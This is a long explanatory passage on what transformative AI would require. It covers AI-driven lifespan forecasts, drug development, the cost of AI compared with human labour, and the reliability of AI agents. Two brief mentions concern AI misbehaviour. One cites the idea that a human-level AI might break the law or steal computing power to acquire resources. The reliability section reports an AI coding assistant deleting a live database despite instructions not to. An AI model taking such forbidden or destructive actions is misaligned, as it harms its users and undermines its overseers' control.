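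He also considers a case in which ageing remains untreated and people have 60 years left instead of 40, which lowers the limit from 97% to about 33%. Nearly all of the benefit in his main case therefore comes from assuming that medicine can stop ageing.

If everyone received a treatment that stopped ageing, the measures of lifespan would also differ widely. Life expectancy is calculated from current death rates, so it would jump to about 1,400 years in the year of the treatment, while the oldest person alive would still be younger than Jeanne Calment, who died at 122.

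### Forecasts for this century

Forecasters who have quantified the medical benefits of AI expect far less than this. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts, and compares their answers with those of the public and of "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results of the institute's survey on the possible benefits of AI, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026.

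Respondents gave separate forecasts for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. They forecast life expectancy in the United States, again calculated from current death rates, and worldwide deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria. The table gives the median expert's answers.

| Forecast | 2023 | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
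| Yearly deaths from the three diseases in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |

The ten-year jump in life expectancy that the Institute describes is the difference between the two scenarios in 2100. Compared with today, Americans would gain 16 years if progress is rapid and six if it is slow.

Even the 16-year gain is less than half of the 36 years that the world gained by 2000. American life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, a 77-year period as long as the one the forecast covers. The median expert therefore expects rapid AI progress to improve on the post-war gain by only about three years, though progress may be harder now that fewer Americans die young. If the 16-year gain came entirely from slower ageing, ageing would have to slow by about 30% under the simple model above.

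The forecast assumes the rapid scenario, in which AI by 2030 does years of research in days or weeks and independently develops new cures for cancer, according to Wladawsky-Berger's summary of the panel's first surveys. Respondents who gave 95 years therefore assumed laboratory breakthroughs and were forecasting how much those breakthroughs would lower death rates over the next 70 years.

In those first surveys, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario, which is different from giving that scenario a 23% probability of coming true. *Introducing LEAP*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, records that the Institute reworded its report after a reader complained about confusion between the two.

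*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* argues that the slow scenario already describes something close to AGI by the end of 2030. If so, the forecast of 85 years may include some benefits from AI, and the ten-year gap would understate AI's total contribution.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is much more optimistic than the panel. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after the arrival of what he calls "powerful AI". He suggested that life expectancy might double to about 150, since it had nearly doubled during the twentieth century.

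The earlier doubling of lifespan gives less support for another than it seems to, because much of it came from saving infants and young adults, who had decades ahead of them. In rich countries few people now die young, so another doubling would have to come almost entirely from old people living longer. Curing every ageing-related disease would raise the world average only to about 90. To reach 150 in the simple model, ageing would have to slow to less than a third of its present speed. Even if Amodei is right about how fast biology will advance, he could be wrong about lifespan, because a century of ordinary research might not have slowed ageing that much.

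Demographers have long warned against assuming that past gains in lifespan will continue. Olshansky (2017), in *Is Life Extension Today a Faustian Bargain?*, argues that medicine now offers less and less extra life at very high cost, and that people will spend most of the added time frail or disabled. He points to neurons that don't replace themselves, and to joints and muscles that wear out, as evidence that the body did not evolve for long use.

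However, he advises attacking ageing itself instead of the diseases that come with it, so he and Amodei could agree about which treatments would matter most. They disagree about whether past trends give any reason to expect such treatments, and nobody yet understands the underlying biology well enough to settle that question.

### From discovery to fewer deaths

An AI discovery must pass through several stages before it saves anyone. Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, and then design a molecule that acts on it. They test the molecule in animals and then in larger and larger groups of patients. If it works, they ask regulators for approval. Health systems then have to pay for the drug and get it to the people who need it.

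Rentosertib shows how far AI has come in drug development. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of older people in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), the company used one AI system to identify the target, a protein called TNIK, and another to generate and refine the molecule.

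The early results are encouraging but come from a small trial. *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*, a report in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior, says that 71 patients in China took part. The researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. After 12 weeks, it had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fallen by 20.3 millilitres in those who took a placebo. Only some of the 71 patients were in those two groups, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

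A Phase III trial, the large test that usually comes before approval, began in September 2026. It aims to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and treat them for 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) describes it as the first Phase III trial of an innovative drug developed with generative AI. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects final approval to take three to four years from the start of Phase III "under favorable conditions", which would mean 2029 or 2030. The trial's main outcome is the yearly decline in lung capacity, so even a clear success would not directly show that patients live longer.

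A cure for pulmonary fibrosis would mean a great deal to patients but would barely change national life expectancy. If a disease causes 1% of deaths, and the people it kills would otherwise have lived 12 more years, eliminating it adds about six weeks to the average life. AI would have to produce a very large number of individual cures to add decades, and people would need to survive long enough to benefit from one after another.

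A drug that slowed ageing could do much more, though a modest effect would be hard to prove. Suppose 10,000 people in their mid-sixties take the drug for a year, 10,000 others take a placebo, and 200 of the placebo group die. If the drug cut deaths by a tenth, about 180 of the treated group would die, and chance could easily produce a difference of 20. Researchers would have to enrol more people or wait for years. If the drug halved deaths to 100, the effect would be obvious.

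Amodei similarly argues that trials are slow largely because researchers have to test drugs that barely work. AI that found much stronger drugs might therefore shorten trials without simulating patients. But researchers would still need ten years to observe harms that take ten years to appear, unless they found a reliable early sign. Insilico reports that patients who took rentosertib had a lower biological age on six "ageing clocks", which estimate age from molecules in the body. Such clocks might one day provide an early sign of success, but a lower reading is not yet proof that a patient will live longer.

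Delivery can hold up progress even when effective drugs exist. The three infectious diseases in the LEAP survey still kill about 2.5 million people a year, although all three are treatable. Many forecasters doubted that drugs discovered by AI would reduce these deaths much in the near term, because they blamed the deaths on poverty and weak health systems. Several thought AI might help more by reducing poverty. The South African figures are more encouraging, since the years of life that 15-year-olds lost to HIV and tuberculosis fell by about seven for boys and twelve for girls in little more than a decade.

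### The money value of added years

Economists estimate what longer life is worth by looking at what people give up for a small reduction in their risk of dying. Suppose 10,000 workers would each accept $1,000 less in pay to move to a safer job, and the move prevents one death among them. Together they give up $10 million to save one life. If the person saved lives another 40 years, each of those years is worth $250,000 on average. (The figures are invented, and a full calculation would give less weight to years far in the future.)

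*The economic value of targeting aging* (2021) applies this kind of reasoning to slower ageing by multiplying a person's age by a number, *δ*, to get a biological age. At *δ* = 1 people age as they do now, and at *δ* = 0.5 an 80-year-old has the health and the death risk of a 40-year-old. At *δ* = 0 nobody ages, which the authors call the Peter Pan case.

People would pay more for an extra year gained through slower ageing than for an extra year without better health. This is because good health is worth more to someone who has longer to enjoy it, and extra years are worth more to someone who is healthy. Each further delay in ageing is still worth somewhat less than the one before.

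Ashwin and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because each further reduction in ageing-related disease is worth more than the last. Compared with cutting these diseases by a quarter, halving them would bring 2.2 times the benefit by 2050, and eliminating them would bring 5.9 times the benefit. But the researchers count years of healthy life across the whole population, while the willingness-to-pay calculation concerns what one person would spend. Each reduction keeps more old people alive, who then benefit from the next one, so the total can grow faster even if each person values further years a little less.

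The value of added years also depends on wealth. Bostrom cites the economists Hall and Jones (2007), who found that as people grow richer, extra consumption soon adds little benefit, while extra years of life remain valuable. Rich societies therefore spend a growing share of their income on health. If AI made people much richer, they would probably value longer life even more compared with other goods.

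Very little of this value may appear in GDP. Suppose a pill costs $10 a year and gives everyone ten more healthy years in retirement. If each healthy year is worth $250,000, each person gains $2.5 million in value, but GDP rises only by what people spend on the pill and on medical care in the extra years. If they retire at the same age as before, about the same output is shared among more people, so output per person falls. If they use their better health to work until 75, output rises. The same medical advance can therefore look good or bad in the growth figures, depending on pension rules and how people choose to use their time.

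Health spending is also a poor guide to the size of the gain. In the Dutch calculations, eliminating cancer would lengthen men's lives but raise their lifetime healthcare costs by 6.5%, mostly because more of them would live long enough to need nursing and residential care. Eliminating mental disorders would improve many lives and lower costs. Measured output could rise in the first case and fall in the second, though both would make people better off.

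A country can make large gains in health without becoming rich. In the countries that are now in the World Bank's lowest income group, life expectancy rose from 44.8 years in 1973 to 64.5 years in 2023, according to Ashwin and colleagues. That gain of nearly 20 years was about twice the gain in high-income countries.

If AI progress is rapid, the LEAP experts expect people to become wealthier as well as healthier. Their median forecast is for advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, more than twice the recent rate. But they don't expect a large change in how people rate their lives. On a scale from 0 to 10, the world average was 5.44 in 2025, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 were only about 5.5 to 5.6, whatever the speed of AI progress. This average leaves out how long people live. Someone who rates her life at 5.5 and lives to 95 has 16 more years at that rating than someone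 who gives the same rating and dies at 79.

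## Whether the system must be cheap

How cheap an AI system must be depends on how it is supposed to change the world. A system that discovered a drug to slow ageing would be worth having even if it cost billions of dollars a year to run, but no hospital could afford an AI nurse at that price.

### Human-level AI at any cost and at human cost

AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, asked whether an AI that reproduced human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year would count as "human-level". Some people use the term for a machine that can do what a person does at any cost and speed. Others use it for a machine that could take a person's place, which has to cost no more than the person and work in the same situations.

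According to AI Impacts, human-level AI at any cost matters for how people will respond to such a machine and whether it might break the law to acquire resources and cause destruction. Human-level AI at human cost matters for the replacement of workers, very fast economic growth and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. AI Impacts limits this last point to "legitimate" AI development, presumably because a machine that stole its computing power wouldn't have to pay for it.

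Writing for the same project, Grace (2015) argued in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that people often imagine human-level AI at any cost and human-level AI at human cost arriving together only because they lack separate words for them. She thought the first could plausibly come years before the second, and that the first should arguably be much less exciting economically.

Surveys of AI researchers have included cost in their main question, which is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and consider only whether such machines are feasible, not whether they have been adopted.

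A machine that did every job better than people but cost ten times as much would not count as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which has to be both better and cheaper than human workers. A forecast date for HLMI is a date for meeting both conditions, and it doesn't show which one the forecaster expects to be met last. The definition also isn't evidence that powerful AI has to be cheap, because the cost condition is a choice about how to define the term.

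HLMI has a stricter cost requirement than Karnofsky's jobs condition, which requires only costs in the human range. Other forecasters have used a specific figure, such as $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work.

### The argument that transformative AI must be cheap

The argument that transformative AI must be cheap rests on two claims: that AI can transform the world only by taking over human work on a very wide scale, and that employers won't replace a worker with a machine that costs more. If both are true, AI cannot be transformative until it costs about as little as human labour.

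Both claims are reasonable for most ordinary work. Replacing a million workers with machines that each cost ten billion dollars a year would take about a hundred times the world's annual economic output.

However, some machines are valuable because they do what no number of workers could. AI Impacts notes that a company may be willing to pay more for a microscope than for a person, and warns that a machine can be worth as much as a person without having anything like a human mind. The example also shows that a costly machine can be worth buying when it replaces nobody, because a thousand people staring at a drop of water wouldn't see the bacteria in it.

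An AI system costing ten billion dollars a year could be worth buying for the same reason. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so the system would cover its cost if its discoveries raised output by about 0.01 per cent. A company might struggle to collect enough of that gain to cover the cost, but a government could pay for the system from taxes. This works only where many people can use the results of a small amount of the system's work, as with a proof or a drug that only has to be found once. It would not work for teaching children or caring for the old, which must be repeated for each person.

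Employers might also accept a loss on each task in exchange for speed or secrecy. A government facing an epidemic might pay far more than a scientist's salary to get a vaccine design this week instead of next year, since hiring more scientists doesn't always make research faster. A state preparing a cyberattack might prefer an expensive machine to a large team of analysts, any of whom could leak the plan. These examples show that the claim about employers can fail, but not how often, because it is unclear how much buyers would pay for these advantages.

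AI research could be another exception, which makes AI Impacts' link between an intelligence explosion and the cost of human labor less certain. A company racing its rivals might pay more than a researcher's salary for a system that does AI research if it saved the company several months. Once a company has hired all the good researchers it can find, it will compare the cost of the system with the value of getting ahead, and wages will matter much less.

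A system that is cheaper to run than a worker may still not be worth adopting, because someone has to pay to build it. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied computer vision, which lets machines interpret images. It estimated that only about 23% of the wages paid for work that computer vision could do went to work worth automating at the costs of the time.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a related method to estimate the cost of computer vision for more than 420 tasks from O*NET, an American database of what each occupation involves. It considers how many separate visual judgements a task requires and how many possible answers each one has. Checking equipment might require 20 judgements with two possible answers, such as working or not. Helping a zoologist identify animals might require a single judgement with 500 possible answers, one for each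 species. The estimates also account for the share of a worker's time spent looking at things, since automating the visual part of a job leaves the rest to be done. An OpenAI language model produced the initial figures for each task, so they are partly guesswork.

A hypothetical example shows why so much exposed work might not be worth automating. Suppose a firm employs five inspectors at $50,000 each, and they spend a tenth of their time on visual checks. The checks cost $25,000 a year in wages. A vision system that cost $100,000 to build and $10,000 a year to maintain would take nearly seven years to pay for itself. A firm with 500 inspectors could recover the same investment in about two weeks. Svanberg's result dates from 2024, and general models that can interpret images without special training may have since made many small uses worthwhile.

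Low prices can also make up for lower quality. AI Impacts imagines AI that replaces every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. Such a system would still fail the HLMI requirement to do the work better.

The argument therefore holds only for AI that changes the world by taking over most jobs. A system could be extremely expensive and still be transformative if its effects came from a few discoveries or from giving one state a decisive advantage.

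### How long an expensive system would stay expensive

Even where AI has to be cheap, the requirement might only delay its effects. Suppose that the first human-level AI costs ten billion dollars a year, as in AI Impacts' example, and that a worker costs $100,000. The machine is 100,000 times too expensive. If the gap is *G* and the price falls by a factor of *r* each year, the machine reaches human cost after

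log *G* ÷ log *r* years.

A 100,000-fold cost gap closes in five years if prices fall tenfold a year, and in about ten and a half years if they fall threefold a year. The table also shows how long a machine would take to reach human cost if it started at only ten times that cost.

| Fall in the price of the same performance | Time to close a 100,000-fold gap | Time to close a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
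| Tenfold a year | 5 years | 1 year |
| Fivefold a year | 7.2 years | 1.4 years |
| Threefold a year | 10.5 years | 2.1 years |
| Tenfold every 4 years | 20 years | 4 years |
| Tenfold every 10–16 years | 50–80 years | 10–16 years |

The two slowest rates are for computer hardware alone. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) estimates that the price of a given amount of computing was falling about tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the longer term. If cheaper hardware were the only source of savings, the ten-billion-dollar machine could stay unaffordable for decades. The faster rates depend on software that gets the same result with less computing.

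In its discussion of human-level AI, AI Impacts warns against inferring a delay from this kind of arithmetic. It finds it hard to say anything useful about the delay, even assuming hardware keeps getting cheaper at a regular pace. Few applications of AI cost more than ten times as much to run as a person, which suggests a short delay, but some do, and an early human-level system might also be much slower than a person.

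If a machine works more slowly than a person, its yearly bill understates the cost gap. If it took ten years to do one year's work, the gap in the example would be a factor of a million, which would take six years to close if costs fell tenfold a year, or about twelve and a half if they fell threefold. A machine that worked at human speed without stopping would do the hours of more than four full-time workers, which would save about eight months at the tenfold rate.

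Because the formula uses logarithms, an error in how fast prices will fall matters much more than an error in the starting price. The calculation also assumes that prices fall at a constant rate, and that someone keeps paying to improve the machine while hardly anyone can afford it.

### Why token prices and task prices can move apart

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. The cost of a task depends on the price per token and the number of tokens the model uses. "Reasoning" models can use very large numbers of tokens because they write out long chains of working before they answer.

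A task can become cheaper even if each token costs more. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. To reach that score, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. The total cost fell roughly threefold while the number of tokens fell more than eightfold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much.

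Costs can rise even as computation gets cheaper if people want better results. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the price of running a model falls tenfold, but raising its score by one per cent takes 100 times as much computation. Reaching the new score then costs ten times as much as reaching the old one did.

Studies of token prices therefore cover only part of the cost. Epoch AI measured how quickly token prices fell for models that reached certain scores on six benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. Across all the scores in the study, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, but the steepest drops were so recent that Epoch AI was unsure they would last.

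In 2026 Epoch AI called this earlier study less than ideal evidence because it didn't account for reasoning models. The study's results were also unusually vulnerable to distortion by models trained for the tests or on the questions themselves.

Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest prices they could find in archived web pages from April 2024 to November 2025, then estimated how the cost of a fixed score changed. Their main results cover only models that scored higher than any earlier model or achieved the same score for less money.

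| Test | Yearly fall in the cost of a fixed score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

A factor below 1 means that cost rose, so the software result is consistent with no fall in cost. It rests on only 13 data points, compared with 53 for the science questions. This is unfortunate, because software repair is the closest of the three to paid work.

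Gundlach and colleagues put the fall in prices at five to ten times a year. They attribute part of it to cheaper hardware and part to competition, which forces sellers to accept lower profits. To isolate technical progress, they looked at models that anyone can download and run, whose sellers have little room to overcharge, and subtracted the effect of cheaper hardware. They attribute the remaining threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. The faster overall rate may be harder to sustain, because competition can't keep lowering prices once sellers have no profit left to give up.

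Over the same period, the cost of running the top-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Matching the previous year's best score became much cheaper, but each new record required a larger model or more reasoning. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test constant, scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast. The difference was smaller for mathematics and software.

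Roodman (2026), also of Epoch AI, has since estimated an even faster fall in cost in *The plunging price of thought*. The paper uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and finds that the cost of a given score has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year.

The best-known example shows a faster fall in cost than the average. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question in early 2025, and that GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for about 0.04 cents just under 18 months later. That is a 750-fold fall, while the average rate of 13-fold a year would give only about 47-fold over 18 months.

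The fall also seems to be slowing. Costs on the five benchmarks fell by 66% a quarter at first but by only 32% a quarter after two years, according to a newspaper report on the research, Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*. Those rates are equivalent to about a 75-fold fall a year at first and a less than fivefold fall a year later.

If the price kept falling by 32% a quarter, a 100,000-fold gap would close in about seven and a half years. If the quarterly fall instead started at 66% and halved every two years, the total reduction would level off at roughly 20,000-fold, and the ten-billion-dollar machine would always cost several times as much as a worker. This is only an illustration, but it shows why the five-year answer is unreliable even though prices have recently fallen faster than it requires.

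### Prices across the whole market

Prices fall much more slowly when economists measure the whole market instead of the cheapest way to reach a fixed score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices with 4,605 benchmark scores and estimates that the per-token price of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval: 10% to 59%). At that rate, a 100,000-fold gap would take more than 22 years to close.

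The average token price of the models on sale rose slightly, but buyers got more for their money because new models were much better and cost about the same as the ones they replaced. Prices of existing models barely moved, so an index that only followed each model's price would fall by just 7% a year. Zhu also found that the improvement came in bursts when new models appeared, and that the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

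The estimated fall in price depends on how well benchmarks measure capability. Six of the ten tests Zhu used to link older models with newer ones showed signs that models may have seen the questions in training. Without those six tests, the models' ranking barely changed, but the estimated fall in price shrank to about 30% a year. The estimate changed because it depends on how far ahead the better models are, which a ranking doesn't show.

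Zhu's rate and Roodman's apply to different buyers. Roodman tracks the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, which suits a buyer who needs one standard of work and switches whenever a cheaper model appears. Zhu averages the price per token across all models on sale, so the estimate misses any savings from models that need fewer tokens.

To capture that saving, Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but the data were too weak to show whether it had risen or fallen. Three calculations gave a rise of about 36% a year, a rise of about 120% and a fall of about 38%, all consistent with no change. The main problem was that the token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. Zhu has withdrawn the result for completed tasks that appeared in the first version of the paper.

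These are also advertised prices. Large customers may get discounts, and Zhu notes that subsidies and competitive strategy can keep prices far from the cost of providing the service. If investors cover part of that cost, employers can replace workers with AI that costs more to provide than the workers cost to employ, at least until the investors want their money back.

### What an hour of AI work costs

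None of these trends shows directly how the cost of AI compares with a human wage. The philosopher Toby Ord made that comparison for AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). He used data from METR, an organisation that measures AI agents' "time horizons". An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50%.

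Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of running it on a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the time a person would need for that task. If running an agent costs $60 for work that would take an engineer two hours, its hourly cost is $30, however long the agent takes. Dividing by human time accounts for longer tasks also costing more when people do them.

Ord used a METR chart that shows how each agent's time horizon grows as spending increases. Dividing METR's total spending by the length of the tasks would have been misleading, because METR wants to find the best each agent can do and often keeps spending long after the agent has stopped improving. For a human engineer, the relationship is nearly a straight line, since eight hours of work costs about eight times as much as one. An agent's time horizon grows quickly at first, but eventually extra spending adds almost nothing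 to it.

At their cheapest, all the agents cost less than the chart's figure of $120 an hour for a human software engineer. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 cost about 40 cents an hour, and o3 cost $40. The agents became far more expensive closer to the limit of what they could do. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but matched the engineer's $120 on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, excluding the cost of checking its work and dealing with the half of its attempts that failed.

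Ord found that agents able to do longer tasks tended to cost more per hour. He considers this moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best agents is rising exponentially, in which case practical uses would fall further behind what METR's tests show to be possible. His data cover only a few models, and he compared costs with time horizons rather than release dates. He also suspects that the figures for OpenAI's models are several times too high, because METR estimated them from the cost of an older model.

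Epoch AI replied that all the models in Ord's comparison were among the best available when they came out. The comparison therefore shows what new abilities cost when they first appear, but not how quickly they get cheaper. Companies can train small models to imitate large ones, teach models to reason in fewer words and run them on better hardware. Epoch AI estimates that such improvements cut the cost of a given ability by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a job that cost $50,000 at first would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that.

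Epoch AI doubts that the cost of a given capability will keep falling indefinitely. Models below a certain size may never have strong general abilities, however well they imitate larger ones. Small models that imitate larger ones also seem to fail more easily in unfamiliar conditions and to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, so benchmark results may exaggerate how quickly real work is getting cheaper.

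Ord and Epoch AI could both be right, since the initial cost of new abilities may be rising while the cost of existing ones falls. On the software tasks in Ord's data, even at $350 an hour, o3 cost only about three times as much as an engineer. If prices fell fivefold a year, that gap would close in about eight months. AI that can do these tasks at any cost would then arrive less than a year before AI that can do them at human cost, a much shorter delay than Grace thought there might be. But these tasks take an engineer no more than a couple of hours, and the cost gap could be much larger for a month-long project.

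If each new ability starts out more expensive than the last, the wait for it to become affordable will lengthen slowly. A system that is ten times more expensive on arrival takes one extra year to reach human cost if prices fall tenfold a year, and about two extra years if they fall threefold. Gundlach and colleagues worry that rising prices at the frontier could concentrate access to the best models among people and organisations with large budgets. For those users, a year or two with abilities that nobody else can afford might be worth far more than the wages saved.

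## Whether the system must be reliable

Ord's hourly cost figures leave out the work of finding and dealing with an agent's failures. When failures are harmless and easy to spot, that work takes little effort, and an unreliable system could still have very large effects. But if a single failure can kill someone, even a system with a high average success rate may be of little use.

Reliability, in the narrow sense, is how consistently a system succeeds at a repeated task under normal conditions. Robustness is how consistently it still succeeds when conditions change or someone tries to make it fail.

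### Average success, consistency and severity

Most benchmarks report average success, which can hide large differences between systems. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their attempts at a set of tasks. Agent A solves the same half of the tasks every time and never the rest, while Agent B has an even chance of solving each task. An employer who had tested both could give Agent A the half it solves and not check the results, but would have to check everything Agent B did.

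Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take their account of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They use the word broadly to cover consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail) and safety (how much harm its failures cause). For robustness, they study only accidental disturbances, not deliberate attacks.

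They score consistency by running each task several times. If the agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)², and its final score is the average over all tasks. Agent A would score 1 and Agent B would score 0. An agent that succeeded nine times out of ten on every task would score 0.64. If its runs were independent, it would almost certainly solve a given task at least once in five attempts, but the chance of it solving the task all five times would be only 59%.

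Rabanser and colleagues assess an agent's safety by multiplying the chance that it breaks a rule by the average harm when it does. They leave the result out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare disasters. They note that American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A benchmark with a few hundred tasks can't detect a failure rate anywhere near that low.

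### Two years of measurements

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

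Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data and asked the agents how confident they were. A language model judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

Average success rose a lot over the two years, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on GAIA's more open-ended tasks. Most agents handled broken tools well, yet many did worse when the researchers put the same request in different words. Recent models gave better estimates of their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better than older models at identifying which of their answers were wrong. Recent models also broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

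An agent that never solves a task gets a consistency score of 1, as does one that always solves it. If an agent went from never solving a task to solving it nine times out of ten, its score would fall from 1 to 0.64 even though it had become far more useful. Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure consistency separately from capability, and their formula does that, but it also means the score can stay flat while an agent becomes much more useful. Their results also come from only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each.

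### Whether reliability holds back use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Princeton study, argue that reliability limits the use of AI agents more than capability does. In *New Paper*, a post about their results, they and Rabanser call the difference the "capability-reliability gap".

Their argument depends on whether a person reviews an agent's work before it takes effect. Programmers can read an AI assistant's code before they use it, which helps explain why coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes. Nobody reviews a refund that an AI customer-service agent issues by itself. In the study's example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest might be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. Replit's coding assistant, for instance, deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

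Reports from companies fit this account. Breunig (2025) reviewed several of them in *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* and found that employees widely use ready-made AI tools, but very few of the agents that companies build get past the pilot stage. Ellison, in *85% of Enterprises Are Testing AI Agents. Only 5% Are Running Them*, takes both figures from Cisco and attributes the gap to poor reliability. The figures alone can't establish the cause, since a pilot can also fail because it costs too much or doesn't work with the company's other software.

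People who expect faster change can reply that reliability will follow capability after a delay. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that 50% and 80% horizons have grown very similarly, and METR expects the same of horizons at higher success rates. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that horizons are growing tenfold a year, though it forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027. At the tenfold rate, in two years an agent could succeed 99% of the time on tasks it completes half the time now, even if its 99% horizon is 70 times shorter than its 50% horizon. An agent that succeeded on every run would also be perfectly consistent by definition, so enough capability must eventually bring consistency.

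Evidence from inside AI companies counts against a short delay. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with OpenAI's data on the research tasks its staff give to AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's trend implied. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade. If he is right, METR's 80% horizon may keep growing steadily while reliability in ordinary work falls further behind.

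### How errors accumulate

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes all of them with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. This assumes that any mistake ruins the whole task. An agent that noticed and corrected half of its mistakes would succeed about 60% of the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a model in which the risk of failure is constant for each minute that a person would need for the task. If the risk per minute is *λ*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

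*S*(*t*) = e^(−*λt*).

The 50% horizon, *T*₅₀, is the length at which this chance equals one half, so *λ* = ln 2 ÷ *T*₅₀. Substituting this into the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate *p*:

*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln *p* ÷ ln 0.5.

For *p* = 0.8, the horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The table gives other success rates and how long each horizon would take to reach the present 50% horizon. Ord assumed that horizons double every seven months, as METR had estimated in 2025. METR's more recent estimate of the doubling time is about 129 days.

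| Success rate | Horizon compared with the 50% horizon | Delay if horizons double every 7 months | Delay if they double every 129 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 0.15 | 19 months | 12 months |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 3.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 5.5 years | 3.3 years |

In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work may be unable to do a two-day project. The model also suggests that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes, since recovery would weaken the link between the number of steps and the chance of failure.

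### Testing the model on METR's figures

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a task takes a human, and reads both horizons off that curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces the results from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026. The table compares these results with Ord's prediction that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

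| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if risk is constant | METR's 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 1 h 35 min | 49 min | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 1 h 54 min | 1 h 6 min | 0.19 |
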